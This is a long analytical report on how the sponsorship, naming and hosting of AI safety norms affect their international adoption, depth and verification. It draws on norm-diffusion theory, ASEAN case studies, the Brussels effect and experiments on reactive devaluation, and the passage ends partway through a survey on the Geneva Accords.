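# How the origin and branding of AI safety norms affects their international uptake

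## What origin, branding and uptake mean

AI safety norms are shared standards for how governments, companies and researchers should build and release artificial intelligence systems. Most are voluntary, though a few are law. They include testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, publishing a plan for severe risks, and reporting accidents. Organisations in a handful of countries wrote many of the best-known norms and want organisations elsewhere to follow them.

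A US laboratory might test each new model for its ability to help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and hold back any model that helps too much. The US government would like rivals and third countries to adopt the same test, since people can use a model released in one country from almost anywhere. It can promote the test as American practice under its American name, or it can remove the American branding, pass the test to an international body and present it as ordinary good engineering that belongs to nobody. Removing the branding may affect whether more countries adopt the test, whether they adopt the same version, and whether anyone checks the results.

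Promoters of AI safety norms most often try to spread evaluations, safety frameworks and incident reporting. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. A safety framework is a company's published statement of which test results it would treat as dangerous and how it would respond. Incident reporting means telling a regulator or the public when an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm.

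Many AI safety norms began in a few American and British organisations. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, dates the first voluntary safety frameworks to September 2023, the month the San Francisco laboratory Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy. By the time of METR's count, twelve companies had published such frameworks, including Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Britain and the United States also set up the first government institutes for AI safety. But other governments write norms too, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists Saudi Arabia's AI ethics principles and China's AI Safety Governance Framework alongside the American risk-management framework. The question of origin arises just as much when China offers a norm to the United States.

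### What a promoter can change

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. A norm's origin is whoever wrote and first promoted it. Its branding is the name, sponsor, host institution and vocabulary it visibly carries. A promoter who wants to make a norm more acceptable abroad can change its branding but not its origin.

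One part of a norm's origin is its sponsor, the government or company that proposes the norm and argues for it. Finnemore and Sikkink write that South Africa's support for the treaty against land mines, under Nelson Mandela, greatly influenced other states, especially in Africa. A sponsor can also make people less willing to accept a norm. Psychologists call it reactive devaluation when people rate a proposal lower because an adversary made it.

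The promoter can also change the name and vocabulary. The US AI Safety Institute dropped "safety" from its name when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Companies rename things too. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) lists Meta's Frontier AI Framework in its references under a new title, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. That document is now at version 2.1, so Meta has revised the text as well as the title, and anyone studying the new title's effect would have to separate it from the effect of the revisions.

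The host institution is the body that keeps the text, convenes the meetings and answers questions about it. Hosts have their own agendas. Finnemore and Sikkink describe how economists at the World Bank resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. A host's staff may reshape a text in the years after its promoter hands it over.

Finally, the promoter can change the authorship by reopening the text and letting new parties write it. A Chinese or Indian delegation that has drafted a clause has a reason to defend it at home, and has also had the chance to remove what it disliked.

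Relabelling a norm means changing its sponsor, its name and vocabulary, or its host without changing its text, while renegotiation means reopening the text to new authors. If a norm gains adopters after relabelling, that is evidence about the effect of labels, but a gain after renegotiation may come from the new content or from the new authors' sense of ownership. Localization, Amitav Acharya's term for local actors rebuilding a foreign norm to fit their own beliefs and institutions, can happen without the original promoters' involvement.

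Adoption is easier to identify for a treaty than for a company policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4. A foreign company that copied the 2023 text word for word would now be following a version Anthropic has replaced, and it is not obvious whether that company has adopted the American norm or departed from it.

Most promoters are interested in the label of neutral best practice, meaning technical good practice that belongs to no country or camp. According to *Best practices in global governance* (2017), governance by best practice differs from other kinds because its claim to authority rests on what people already do. But political actors deliberately create best practices to steer others towards goals they have chosen. The approach suits a world with many competing authorities, and it can also hide who holds power.

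Louis and Maertens (2021), in *Why International Organizations Hate Politics*, show how such neutrality works day to day. The International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, runs a helpdesk that answers questions about its labour standards and publishes the answers without naming who asked. To stay neutral, the helpdesk's staff advise on what a company should do but give up the power to say that a particular company has broken the standards. Trade unions and campaigners, by contrast, often name companies that have broken them and sometimes take those companies to court. By February 2019 the helpdesk had answered 1,098 queries, more than three quarters of them from multinational enterprises. Nobody knows how many of those companies would have written to an office that also passed judgement, so the figure cannot show that neutrality attracted them.

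### Four levels of uptake

Uptake has four levels, and a country can reach one without reaching the next, so a count of adopters depends on which level is counted. In the invented example below, the norm is that developers must test whether every large model can help with pathogens before they release it. The country, Arvenia, released ten such models in a year.

| Level of uptake | What it takes | Arvenia's record |
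|---|---|---|
| Endorsement in words | A minister or chief executive signs a statement in favour | The minister signed |
| Formal adoption | The state joins the agreement, or a company publishes its own policy | Parliament ratified the agreement |
| Implementation | Domestic rules, staff and procedures put the norm into effect | Developers filed test reports on 4 of the 10 models |
| Verified compliance | Someone other than the adopter confirms that practice matches the norm | 0 of 10: no outsider has seen a test |

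A diplomat who counts signatures or ratifications will record Arvenia as a full success, though an inspector would find nothing to record. Sociologists use the term decoupling for adopting a norm formally while practice stays the same. It need not involve bad faith. Arvenia's ministry may have been sincere but never received the money to hire testers.

The levels follow distinctions that scholars of treaties already make. In *Compliance with International Agreements*, Simmons (1998) separates implementation, the domestic rules meant to bring about compliance, from compliance, which is behaviour that fits the agreement. She separates both from effectiveness, since states can comply perfectly with a badly designed agreement without reducing the problem. For example, if Arvenia's test misses the most dangerous kinds of help, ten honest reports out of ten will not make anyone safer.

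Some companies have stopped at the lowest level of uptake. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes an undated list of six signatories that had published none: 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI from China, Mistral AI from France, Inflection AI from the United States, and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi. Because one of the six is American, foreign origin cannot be the whole explanation for this.

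Absence from a list is weak evidence that a practice doesn't exist, though. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 AI products that carry out tasks for their users, found a safety framework for only one of the five products from developers incorporated in China. The index cautions that the other four may have practices that are not publicly documented. A low score at the third or fourth level can therefore mean that a country does nothing or that outsiders cannot see what it does.

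### Depth and verification

The depth of a norm is how far it requires its adopters to change what they would have done anyway. The definition comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* The paper argues that states tend to sign treaties they can keep. It was a reply to scholars who had concluded that enforcement matters little because states keep most of their treaties with little of it. The paper compares this reasoning to that of a school board member who finds that an orchestra that cut rehearsals plays as few wrong notes as one that didn't, and decides that rehearsals do no good, overlooking that the first orchestra switched to easier music.

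Suppose Arvenia's developers would have tested three of the ten models without any agreement. The norm requires ten tests, so its depth is seven. Developers ran four, so the norm led to one additional test. If the promoters had instead written that developers "should consider" testing "where appropriate", the norm's depth would have been zero and Arvenia would have complied fully.

Deep agreements are also harder to sustain. Downs and colleagues modelled two states that each set tariffs at 100 percent when they do not cooperate. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of keeping the treaty, so the states need a heavier threat of retaliation. A threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even a threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the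 model's assumptions, but the pattern also applies to AI, because a laboratory that holds back a profitable model loses more if its rivals cheat than one that only publishes a document.

Retaliation also requires someone to notice the cheating, so depth depends on verification, meaning checks by someone other than the adopter that the norm is being followed. In the United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), a panel of sixteen government experts, with members from the United States, Russia and China, described verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. A later United Nations paper stresses that this judgement is political as well as technical, however objective the data. The 2007 panel also acknowledged that some violations may escape detection or look innocent, especially those involving goods with both civilian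 and military uses. AI models have both kinds of use.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into checking what developers declare and checking that they have left nothing out. In Arvenia, inspectors would have to confirm that the four reports are true and that nobody trained an eleventh model in a data centre missing from the register. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually do this with several independent methods, from security features inside AI chips to interviews with staff, but many of the technical tools do not yet exist or lack serious testing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often make up for missing technology. But access is political, and a government may well refuse a rival's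 officials access that it would grant to an international body.

### Two claims to test

People who favour neutral presentation usually claim that it widens uptake, meaning that more countries adopt the same norm, and move further up the four levels, when it does not seem to belong to one country. Critics claim that it reduces depth and verification. Both claims can be true, and many practitioners seem to assume that they are.

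Evidence against the claim about uptake would include officials rating an identical text the same whoever proposed it, or norms with a strong national brand spreading as widely as neutral ones. The brand itself might also have attracted adopters, as when a company copies a famous laboratory because its customers recognise the name. Even if neutral norms gained more adopters, these might be states that matter little to the norm's success. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical when a norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, so a state that neither made nor used land mines was not critical to the norm against them. For a norm about the most capable AI models, forty new signatures from countries that train none would matter less than one from China or the United States.

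The claim about depth and verification would fail if promoters had often removed a norm's national branding but kept its requirements and inspectors, or if neutral hosting turned out to be what made inspection possible. Critics usually give the second possibility too little weight, because rivals who would never admit each other's inspectors may admit those of a body they both belong to. Most AI norms also began as voluntary company policies with little outside checking, so relabelling them could not have removed much verification.

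The main obstacle to testing whether neutral branding increases uptake or makes norms shallower is that promoters who relabel a norm often soften it at the same time. When they remove the sponsor's name, they may also turn a duty into a recommendation or cut the paragraph on inspections. If more countries then sign, it is hard to tell whether the neutral label or the weaker terms attracted them. The softening can also produce the loss of depth that critics blame on neutrality, so if it isn't measured, both claims can look true. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, see shared protocols as one of the easier subjects for rivals to cooperate on, but warn that politicised drafting can damage the protocols' scientific rigour.

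A fair test would compare the original and softened texts of a norm, each under its original label and under a neutral one. Real cases mostly involve either the original text under its original label or a softened text under a neutral label. Experiments can test the other two combinations, but only by asking people about hypothetical agreements. For real cases, the best available substitute is to compare the text before and after relabelling and look for each "shall" that became a "should".

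## Theories of how norms spread and what they predict about origin

Scholars disagree about whether a norm's foreign origin helps or hinders its spread. Some think norms spread furthest when admired states promote them and the wording applies to everybody. Others think people in the receiving country decide the outcome, and that they mostly accept foreign ideas they can rework. A third group doubts that presentation matters much, since powerful states and large markets can spread their rules whatever those rules are called.

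### The norm life cycle

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the spread of a successful norm into three stages: emergence, cascade and internalization. Different people promote the norm at each stage, and states adopt it for different reasons, so its origin could matter a great deal early on and hardly at all later.

Emergence depends on norm entrepreneurs, people with strong views about how others should behave who try to persuade them. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues wanted armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral, and had to win over commanders who regarded captured doctors and supplies as spoils of war. Most new norms conflict with an older one, as this one did. Entrepreneurs therefore put much of their effort into framing, choosing words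 that make people see something as a problem.

Norm promoters also need an organisation to work from and, in most cases, written rules. Written rules define violations and give states a procedure for punishing them. After the 1991 Gulf War, for example, existing rules on chemical and biological weapons helped states coordinate sanctions on Iraq and an invasive inspection regime. A promoter who blurs a norm's wording to attract signatures loses some of that benefit.

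In a cascade, states adopt the norm in quick succession, many without any domestic campaign for it. Governments that have adopted it praise those that follow and censure those that don't, sometimes adding sanctions or incentives. Finnemore and Sikkink think this works because governments want to belong and their leaders want others to think well of them. Approval from abroad also strengthens leaders at home.

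In the norm life cycle, a norm is internalized when people stop arguing about it. Few people now debate, for example, whether medical staff should have immunity in war. Much of this happens through professional training, which teaches doctors, soldiers and lawyers what to value as well as what to do. Promoters of neutral best practice also want people to follow a rule without asking who wrote it. But in the life cycle, norms reach that stage only after years of open argument, which a neutral label is meant to avoid.

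A tipping point separates a norm's emergence from its cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest that it rarely comes before about a third of states have adopted the norm. Their main numerical example is women's suffrage. Twenty states, roughly a third of those that existed in 1930, gave women the vote in the 82 years after the 1848 women's rights convention at Seneca Falls, New York. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years.

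Before 1930 no country adopted women's suffrage without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but after 1930 countries did so without it. Some of the original campaigners came from two great powers, the United States and Britain, but New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first to give women the vote, ten to twenty years before either great power.

The ban on land mines looks like a second case. By May 1997 about 60 states, again roughly a third, supported a ban. Finnemore and Sikkink report that 124 states ratified the treaty that December, but it only opened for signature that month. It came into force in March 1999, after forty states had ratified it, so the quick cascade consisted of signatures rather than ratifications.

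The one-third figure is a pattern in past cases. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody has explained why norms tip or can predict when one will. The figure also gives every state equal weight, so they add the idea of critical states. France and Britain both made land mines, and their decision in mid-1997 to support the treaty banning them may have helped set off the cascade. The cascade went ahead even though the United States refused to support the treaty. A third of the United Nations' 193 members is 65 states, and an AI norm could reach that number without any critical state.

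### Which norms travel furthest

Finnemore and Sikkink also collect hypotheses about why some norms spread and others don't. The most relevant to origin is the prominence hypothesis, which they take from the political scientist Ann Florini and which holds that states copy norms from states they regard as successful. A Western origin has therefore often been an advantage, and almost all the early leaders on women's suffrage were Western. Success need not mean military power, since the conquerors of Greece and China adopted many norms of the people they had conquered.

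If the prominence argument is right, a promoter who removes an admired country's name from a norm gives up an advantage. But admiration varies by audience. Wimmer (2021) describes a polycentric world of overlapping domains within which practices spread, so an American name could help a norm in one domain and hurt it in another. Admiration also fades, and Finnemore and Sikkink expect norms to lose standing when people associate them with the losing side of a war or with an economic failure. They expect the most eager adopters to be states that are unsure of their own status, and cite research finding that Japan was more open than Germany to international refugee norms because it was less secure about its leadership role. These theories don't separate the effect of a label from the other effects of having a powerful sponsor, so experimenters have tried changing only the name on a proposal.

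Norms worded as claims about what is good for all people everywhere also seem to have more room to spread than norms that belong to a particular place, such as the Balinese customs that the anthropologist Clifford Geertz described. Clear and specific norms seem to work better than vague ones. Both findings support removing national references from a text. But the easiest way for drafters to reach universal agreement is often to make the text vague, and then the two findings conflict.

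Some scholars think a norm's content matters more than its form. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argue that norms against bodily harm to the vulnerable and norms of legal equality cross cultures especially well. This would explain why campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while a temperance campaign run by many of the same people did not. Richard Price, who studied the ban on chemical weapons, disagrees. He argues that chemical weapons are no more terrible than others that states never banned, and that campaigners benefited from being able to attach the new ban to an older prohibition on poison.

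The clearest case of relabelling in this literature is the campaign against cutting girls' genitals. Opponents made little headway while they called the practice "female circumcision", because many societies value male circumcision. They gained many more supporters after they replaced "circumcision" with "mutilation" and campaigned under the heading of violence against women. The practice they opposed was the same, so the new name probably helped, although they had also tied their argument to human rights. It helped by making the norm sound more moral and urgent, whereas people who promote a norm as technical best practice make it sound more neutral.

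### Localization

In Kenya in the 1930s, outside campaigners failed to ban female circumcision because nationalists saw the practice as part of their culture. Around 1900, outside campaigners against foot binding in China succeeded because Chinese reformers already wanted to improve women's status as part of strengthening the nation. Acharya, in *How Ideas Spread* (2004), uses this contrast to argue that whether a foreign norm takes hold depends on what local people already believe and want. He criticizes much earlier scholarship for casting transnational campaigners as teachers and treating resistance to them as illegitimate.

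Acharya borrows the idea of localization from historians of Southeast Asia. Rulers there sought out Indian ideas about kingship because those ideas strengthened their authority, and kept their existing beliefs alongside the new ones. Thai shrines housed Buddhist deities next to local spirits.

Localization can involve three techniques:

- **Framing** presents the foreign norm in terms the local audience already values.
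- **Grafting** attaches it to an existing norm, as campaigners did with chemical weapons and poison.
- **Pruning** cuts away the parts that do not fit.

Outsiders usually do the framing and grafting. In localization, local people take the initiative, and they may start by relabelling the norm and go on to change its substance.

Acharya expects localization when local institutions are still respected but no longer seem adequate to new problems. Localization also needs local advocates who are not seen as agents of foreigners, an existing norm onto which the new one can be grafted, and some prospect that the local tradition will gain standing abroad. He tests this on two proposals put to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in the 1990s.

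The proposal that succeeded began as a European idea called common security, the view that rivals become safer through reassurance and shared institutions than through deterrence. Between 1986 and 1990, leaders of the Soviet Union, Canada and Australia proposed a Pacific body modelled on the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE), an East-West forum whose members accepted binding military obligations and intrusive verification. ASEAN's members disliked the proposal because they avoided military cooperation as a group, preferred informal arrangements to legal ones, and had an official policy of keeping outside powers out of the region's affairs. Ali Alatas, a former Indonesian foreign minister, later told Acharya, "You cannot just take European institutions and plant them in Asia."

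Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, then dropped the European comparison. A network of Southeast Asian think tanks worked with Western scholars to recast the idea as "cooperative security". They kept the principle of including adversaries and the rejection of deterrence, but cut the legally binding measures and the CSCE's link between regional security and how governments behave at home. A 1991 paper from the network made the outsiders' proposal look like a local initiative. The result was the ASEAN Regional Forum, which first met in 1994 and included the United States, China, Russia and Japan.

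The forum was always branded, with ASEAN's name replacing the European one. A proposal to use a more neutral name, the Asian Regional Forum, failed. ASEAN's members hosted every annual ministerial meeting, and its treaty became the forum's code of conduct. China was wary of a multilateral forum at first but came round after ASEAN took the lead. Officials in Beijing told Acharya that it mattered to them that the forum would not undertake defence cooperation or give the United States a privileged role.

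The CSCE backed its military confidence-building measures with inspections, but the ASEAN Regional Forum gave up verification and made its own measures voluntary. Its planners also changed "conflict resolution" to "elaboration of approaches to conflicts" because they thought the original phrase too Western and intrusive. After ten years, the forum still had no secretariat.

ASEAN's members largely rejected the other proposal. In July 1997, as a financial crisis spread through the region, Malaysia's deputy prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, suggested "constructive intervention", meaning help for weaker members with elections, legal reform and civil society. Surin Pitsuwan, who became Thailand's foreign minister later that year, built on the idea by proposing that members speak openly about each other's domestic affairs when these affected the rest of the region. Thai officials thought the name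 sounded too radical and changed it to "flexible engagement", and Pitsuwan left out any mention of sanctions or coercion. Other ministers still saw both men as agents of a Western agenda. In July 1998 Pitsuwan dropped the term, and ASEAN settled on "enhanced interaction". This produced an informal system for monitoring members' economies and a three-minister crisis-prevention group that ASEAN told to keep out of members' internal affairs.

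The idea failed under three different names, even after being softened considerably, which suggests that relabelling achieves little when a norm conflicts with a rule its audience still believes in. Here the rule was non-interference, which Singapore's foreign minister credited with keeping peace among ASEAN's members since its founding. By contrast, the policy of excluding outside powers had already lost support within ASEAN when cooperative security replaced it.

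Two cases cannot show which of Acharya's conditions mattered most, since all of them favoured cooperative security. Cooperative security was also the shallower norm by Downs and colleagues' measure of depth. Joining the forum meant attending meetings and taking voluntary steps, while flexible engagement meant tolerating public criticism from neighbours. That difference alone might explain why cooperative security succeeded and flexible engagement did not.

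### Norms made in opposition

In *Norm Subsidiarity and Regional Orders*, Acharya argues that local actors sometimes create their own norms, instead of adapting foreign ones, to protect their autonomy from more powerful actors who dominate, neglect or abuse them. He calls this norm subsidiarity. His main case is the 1955 Asian-African conference at Bandung, Indonesia, where leaders including India's Jawaharlal Nehru promoted a norm against joining Cold War alliances such as the American-backed Southeast Asia Treaty Organization. He also finds examples in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa.

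Neutral branding does not resolve the objection behind subsidiarity, which is about who has power over the rules, and claiming to speak for everyone can strengthen that objection. *Alternate Norms* argues that claims of universality for liberal norms provoke resistance, and that regional powers respond by building parallel norms and institutions through regional organisations. This nearly contradicts the hypothesis that universal claims help norms spread. Both could hold, since a universal claim may reassure states that helped create the norm and irritate those that did not. Chinese bodies have written their own AI safety norms, and it is not always clear whether these are localized versions of existing norms or rivals to them.

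Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that norms can also take off because great powers oppose them, when campaigners and leading states actively promote the change. The United States, Russia and China opposed both the 1997 treaty against land mines and the 2008 convention against cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and both agreements spread quickly. Governments joined early to be seen as leaders and because campaigners praised those that did. In her account, copying peers and shaming laggards did little at this stage, and the cascade began sooner than the norm life cycle would suggest.

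A government may gain little prestige from adopting an AI practice that isn't associated with anyone in particular, and more from championing one that Washington or Beijing dislikes. But the largest military powers stayed out of the two treaties, so a norm on frontier AI that spread in this way might collect many signatures without those of the critical states.

### General descriptions and expert networks

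Another mechanism, theorization, favours neutral presentation more directly. In *Institutional Conditions for Diffusion* (1993), the sociologists David Strang and John Meyer use the term for turning what one organisation does into a general model, with abstract categories and an account of cause and effect. They argue that practices spread more easily once this has happened. For example, "Anthropic's staff ran these tests on this model" becomes "developers of highly capable models should test for severe risks before release, because safeguards are harder to add afterwards". A company in Seoul or Abu Dhabi can see that it is also a developer and has a reason to copy the practice.

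When a practice is theorized, the general version usually leaves out the details that made it work where it began, such as who could halt a release and which staff had time to run the tests. It is also easier to adopt without much thought. Organisations conform to shared beliefs about what a proper organisation does, which Boxenbaum, following earlier sociologists, calls "rationalized myths" in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*. A company that publishes a safety framework because proper AI companies have one may never ask whether the framework would stop a release. Theorization therefore predicts wide formal adoption and a good deal of decoupling between policy and practice.

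The other mechanism works through experts. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, studied epistemic communities, his term for networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a field who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a practical project. Governments facing a technical problem they do not understand turn to these experts for advice. The experts tell them what the problem is and which responses make sense, and some take jobs in ministries and international secretariats, where they continue to influence policy beyond any single decision. When experts in several countries share the same beliefs, their governments tend to adopt similar policies.

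Finnemore and Sikkink describe how ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies to clean up the Mediterranean and to staff them with like-minded ecologists. Haas and his contributors found that expert communities also shaped negotiations on the ozone layer, whaling, nuclear arms control and trade in services. In each field, an idea's country of origin should matter less than whether local experts accept it. For example, an evaluation method that Indian researchers already use would need little promotion from an American institute.

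One of Haas's contributors, John Ikenberry, studied the economic settlement that Britain and the United States reached after the Second World War and found that experts could agree only in areas away from political conflict. Haas concludes that experts influence the form of specific policies, but how far states follow the experts still depends heavily on the international distribution of power. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticises most later research on epistemic communities for focusing on scientists and on single cases. AI is a harder case than ozone in one respect, because its experts work disproportionately for companies that the norms would constrain.

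### Power and market access

Sceptics think norms spread mainly through power rather than presentation. Powerful states can offer aid, threaten sanctions or close their markets, and weaker states adopt the rules they have to. If the sceptics are right, a neutral label does little or nothing to increase uptake.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford set out what she calls the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and then in a book, *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She argues that the European Union spreads its rules abroad without asking any other government to agree. To do this, it needs a large market, officials able to write and enforce rules, and a willingness to set strict ones. The rules must also cover something that cannot easily move away, such as sales to European consumers, and following one standard everywhere must cost companies less than running separate versions. Companies then adopt the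 European standard worldwide, and some lobby their own governments to impose it on competitors.

Much depends on the last condition. Suppose a developer earns €25 million a year in a strict market. Testing all its models to the strict standard costs €6 million. Testing only the models it sells there costs €2 million, plus €7 million to maintain a separate product line. The developer tests everything, because €6 million is less than €9 million and far less than the revenue it would lose by leaving. If a separate line cost only €1 million, the developer would maintain one, for €3 million in total including testing, and apply the strict standard only to the models it sells in that market.

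When the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to its consumers worldwide. Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, out of the law's reach. Developers would probably apply tests of a model's dangerous abilities worldwide, as Microsoft did with data rights, since they can test a model once and use the result everywhere. Inspections by a regulator are easier to confine to one country. A developer with no European customers has no reason to accept either requirement.

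Through the Brussels effect, developers can implement a rule that neither they nor their governments have endorsed. A developer may follow the rule fully even if its government has never signed anything and nobody involved admires the rule's author or even notices who wrote it. This challenges theories that treat persuasion as the first step in how norms spread.

Power has been less effective at spreading norms among governments. The European Union threatened to block economic cooperation with ASEAN if it admitted Burma, then under military rule, and ASEAN admitted Burma in 1997 anyway. Acharya argues that his two cases also contradict the view that great powers decide which norms spread. ASEAN accepted cooperative security, which the United States at first opposed, and rejected flexible engagement, which was closer to what Washington and the Europeans wanted. Michael Leifer, a scholar of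 the region, had argued in 1999 that the ASEAN Regional Forum was a product of power politics, a way to cope with America's apparent retreat from East Asia. Acharya answers that only Singapore and Thailand had that aim, and that offering the United States military bases would have served it better. His answer weakens the claim that the strongest state gets its way, but it does less against the broader claim that power matters, since China's interest in a forum without American privileges was also a calculation about power.

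### Whose interests a neutral practice serves

Critics of neutral best practice accept that power matters but object to hiding it. Somebody chose what the practice covers, and calling it technical discourages others from asking who. A list of severe AI risks that includes pathogens and cyberattacks but leaves out mass surveillance or lost jobs reflects its writers' priorities, even if it is plainly worded. Professionals who serve no government also bring commitments to their work. Finnemore and Sikkink note that economists, ecologists and lawyers acquire different biases from their training, and Haas defines an expert community partly by its shared values.

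There are two good replies to this criticism. First, a rule can suit both its author and its adopters. A country that learns to detect dangerous models benefits no matter who designed the test. Second, adopters are less naive than the criticism implies. ASEAN's officials knew where the idea of common security came from, took what they wanted and discarded the rest. Some preferred proposals that looked local, because these were easier to defend among colleagues.

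These replies are strongest where adopters can change the text. ASEAN had think tanks that could redraft a proposal and enough standing to insist on the result. A small state that receives a finished testing protocol and has no laboratory to judge it lacks both. For such a state, a neutral label removes useful information about whom to distrust, and renegotiation would help only if someone paid for the expertise needed to take part. The criticism is therefore stronger against relabelling than against renegotiation, and a promoter could answer much of it by publishing who drafted the text and what they left out.

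### What each theory predicts

None of these scholars compared relabelling with renegotiation directly, so the predictions below are inferences from their arguments.

| Theory | If a promoter relabels the norm | If new parties renegotiate the text |
|---|---|---|
| Norm life cycle | May help persuade early adopters; matters less once a cascade begins | Helps if it wins critical states and the text still defines a violation |
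| Prominence | Reduces uptake where people admire the original sponsor; may raise it where they distrust the sponsor | Helps if the new authors are themselves admired |
| Localization | Helps a little, and more if credible local advocates do it | Raises uptake, often with weaker obligations and checks |
| Norm subsidiarity | Fails, because the objection is to who controls the rules | Helps only if control really moves; otherwise rival norms appear |
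| Theorization | Raises formal adoption if the norm is also put in general terms; practice may not follow | Little effect unless the new text is also more general |
| Expert communities | Little effect where local experts already accept the norm | Helps if experts do the drafting and the issue stays out of political conflict |
| Great-power opposition | May reduce uptake, by removing the prestige of defying a great power | Spreads a norm among smaller states while great powers stay out |
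| Power and market access | No effect | Little effect, unless the changes alter what compliance costs or who can enforce it |

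## Experiments and surveys on who a proposal comes from

Showing people the same proposal under different names is the most direct way to test whether the label matters. Psychologists began doing this during the Cold War, and political scientists have since used the method to study endorsements by the United Nations and by foreign governments. In AI experiments, researchers have mostly asked people to rate products, so much of the evidence on norms comes from studies of peace plans and women's rights.

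### Proposals from an adversary

In the 1980s Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger, psychologists at Stanford University, asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for both superpowers to make drastic cuts in their nuclear weapons. They told some people that the plan came from President Ronald Reagan, others that it came from an unnamed group of policy analysts, and the rest that it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Of those told it was Reagan's plan, 90 percent thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States, compared with 80 percent of those told it was the analysts' and 44 percent of those told it was Gorbachev's.

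Ross and Stillinger called this effect reactive devaluation. Here a single changed name moved the result by 46 points.

The unnamed analysts are the study's closest equivalent to neutral best practice. Support was 36 points higher when the proposal was attributed to them than when it was attributed to Gorbachev, and 10 points higher still when it was attributed to Reagan. But Americans stopped on an American street probably pictured American analysts, so a proposal from a body with no nationality might have received less support.

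These figures give a rough idea of when a promoter should drop a sponsor's name from a plan. Suppose part of an audience regards the sponsor as these pedestrians regarded Reagan, and the rest as they regarded Gorbachev. With the name on the plan, 90 percent of the first group and 44 percent of the second approve. Without it, 80 percent of both approve. Dropping the name therefore raises overall approval once the second group exceeds about 22 percent of the audience. An American president would keep his name on a plan presented to Americans, but might drop it when addressing the whole world.

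Ross and his colleagues also found devaluation where the other side was hardly an enemy. During the campaign against apartheid, students wanted Stanford to sell its South African assets. They rated several compromise plans, including the one the university eventually chose, more highly while the plans were still hypothetical. Ross (1995), in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, argued that negotiators tend to think less of a proposal once the other side has offered it. An AI norm may therefore lose support once it is offered, whatever its name.

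Psychologists have suggested several causes of reactive devaluation. Ross emphasised naive realism, people's belief that they see the world as it is and that those who disagree must be seeing it wrongly. *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*, the Association for Psychological Science's account of one of his talks, describes reactive devaluation as the hardest to overcome of the barriers that naive realism creates. Another possible cause is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If loss aversion were the main cause, renaming a proposal would help little, because each side would still have to give up the same things.

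Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" peace proposal*, ran three studies among people whose lives a real negotiation would affect. In the first, Israeli Jews rated an actual Israeli plan lower when they believed Palestinians had written it than when they believed, correctly, that it came from their own government. In the second, both Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side, which for the Arab participants meant Israel.

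The second study also included a proposal attributed to Israel's government, which was then dovish, meaning inclined to compromise with the Palestinians. Arab participants thought this proposal relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries. Jewish hawks, who opposed such compromises, reacted the same way even though the government was their own, but Jewish doves did not. People can evidently treat a political opponent at home as the other side, so an American AI norm could lose support among Americans because of which president announced it.

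In the third study, Maoz and colleagues examined construal, the way people interpret a proposal's terms. If an AI agreement calls for "independent inspectors", a Chinese official who thinks Washington drafted it may picture American intelligence officers. The same official might picture engineers from Singapore if the draft came from Singapore. Changing the sponsor's name can therefore change what a text means to its readers even when the wording stays the same. If the text names the inspecting body and lists what its staff may see, readers' interpretation should depend less on the sponsor than if it says only "independent inspectors".

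A later experiment is harder to reconcile with these results. In spring 2006, researchers telephoned 450 Israelis about the Geneva Accords, a peace plan that unofficial Israeli and Palestinian delegations had negotiated. They asked each person to imagine that a poll had found most Israelis in favor of the plan, that it had found most opposed, or that no information was available. They varied Palestinian opinion in the same way. When most Israelis supposedly supported the plan, 57 percent of respondents said they would vote for it, compared with 39 percent when most supposedly opposed it. Palestinian opinion made no difference to how people said they would vote or to whether they thought the plan was good for Israel.

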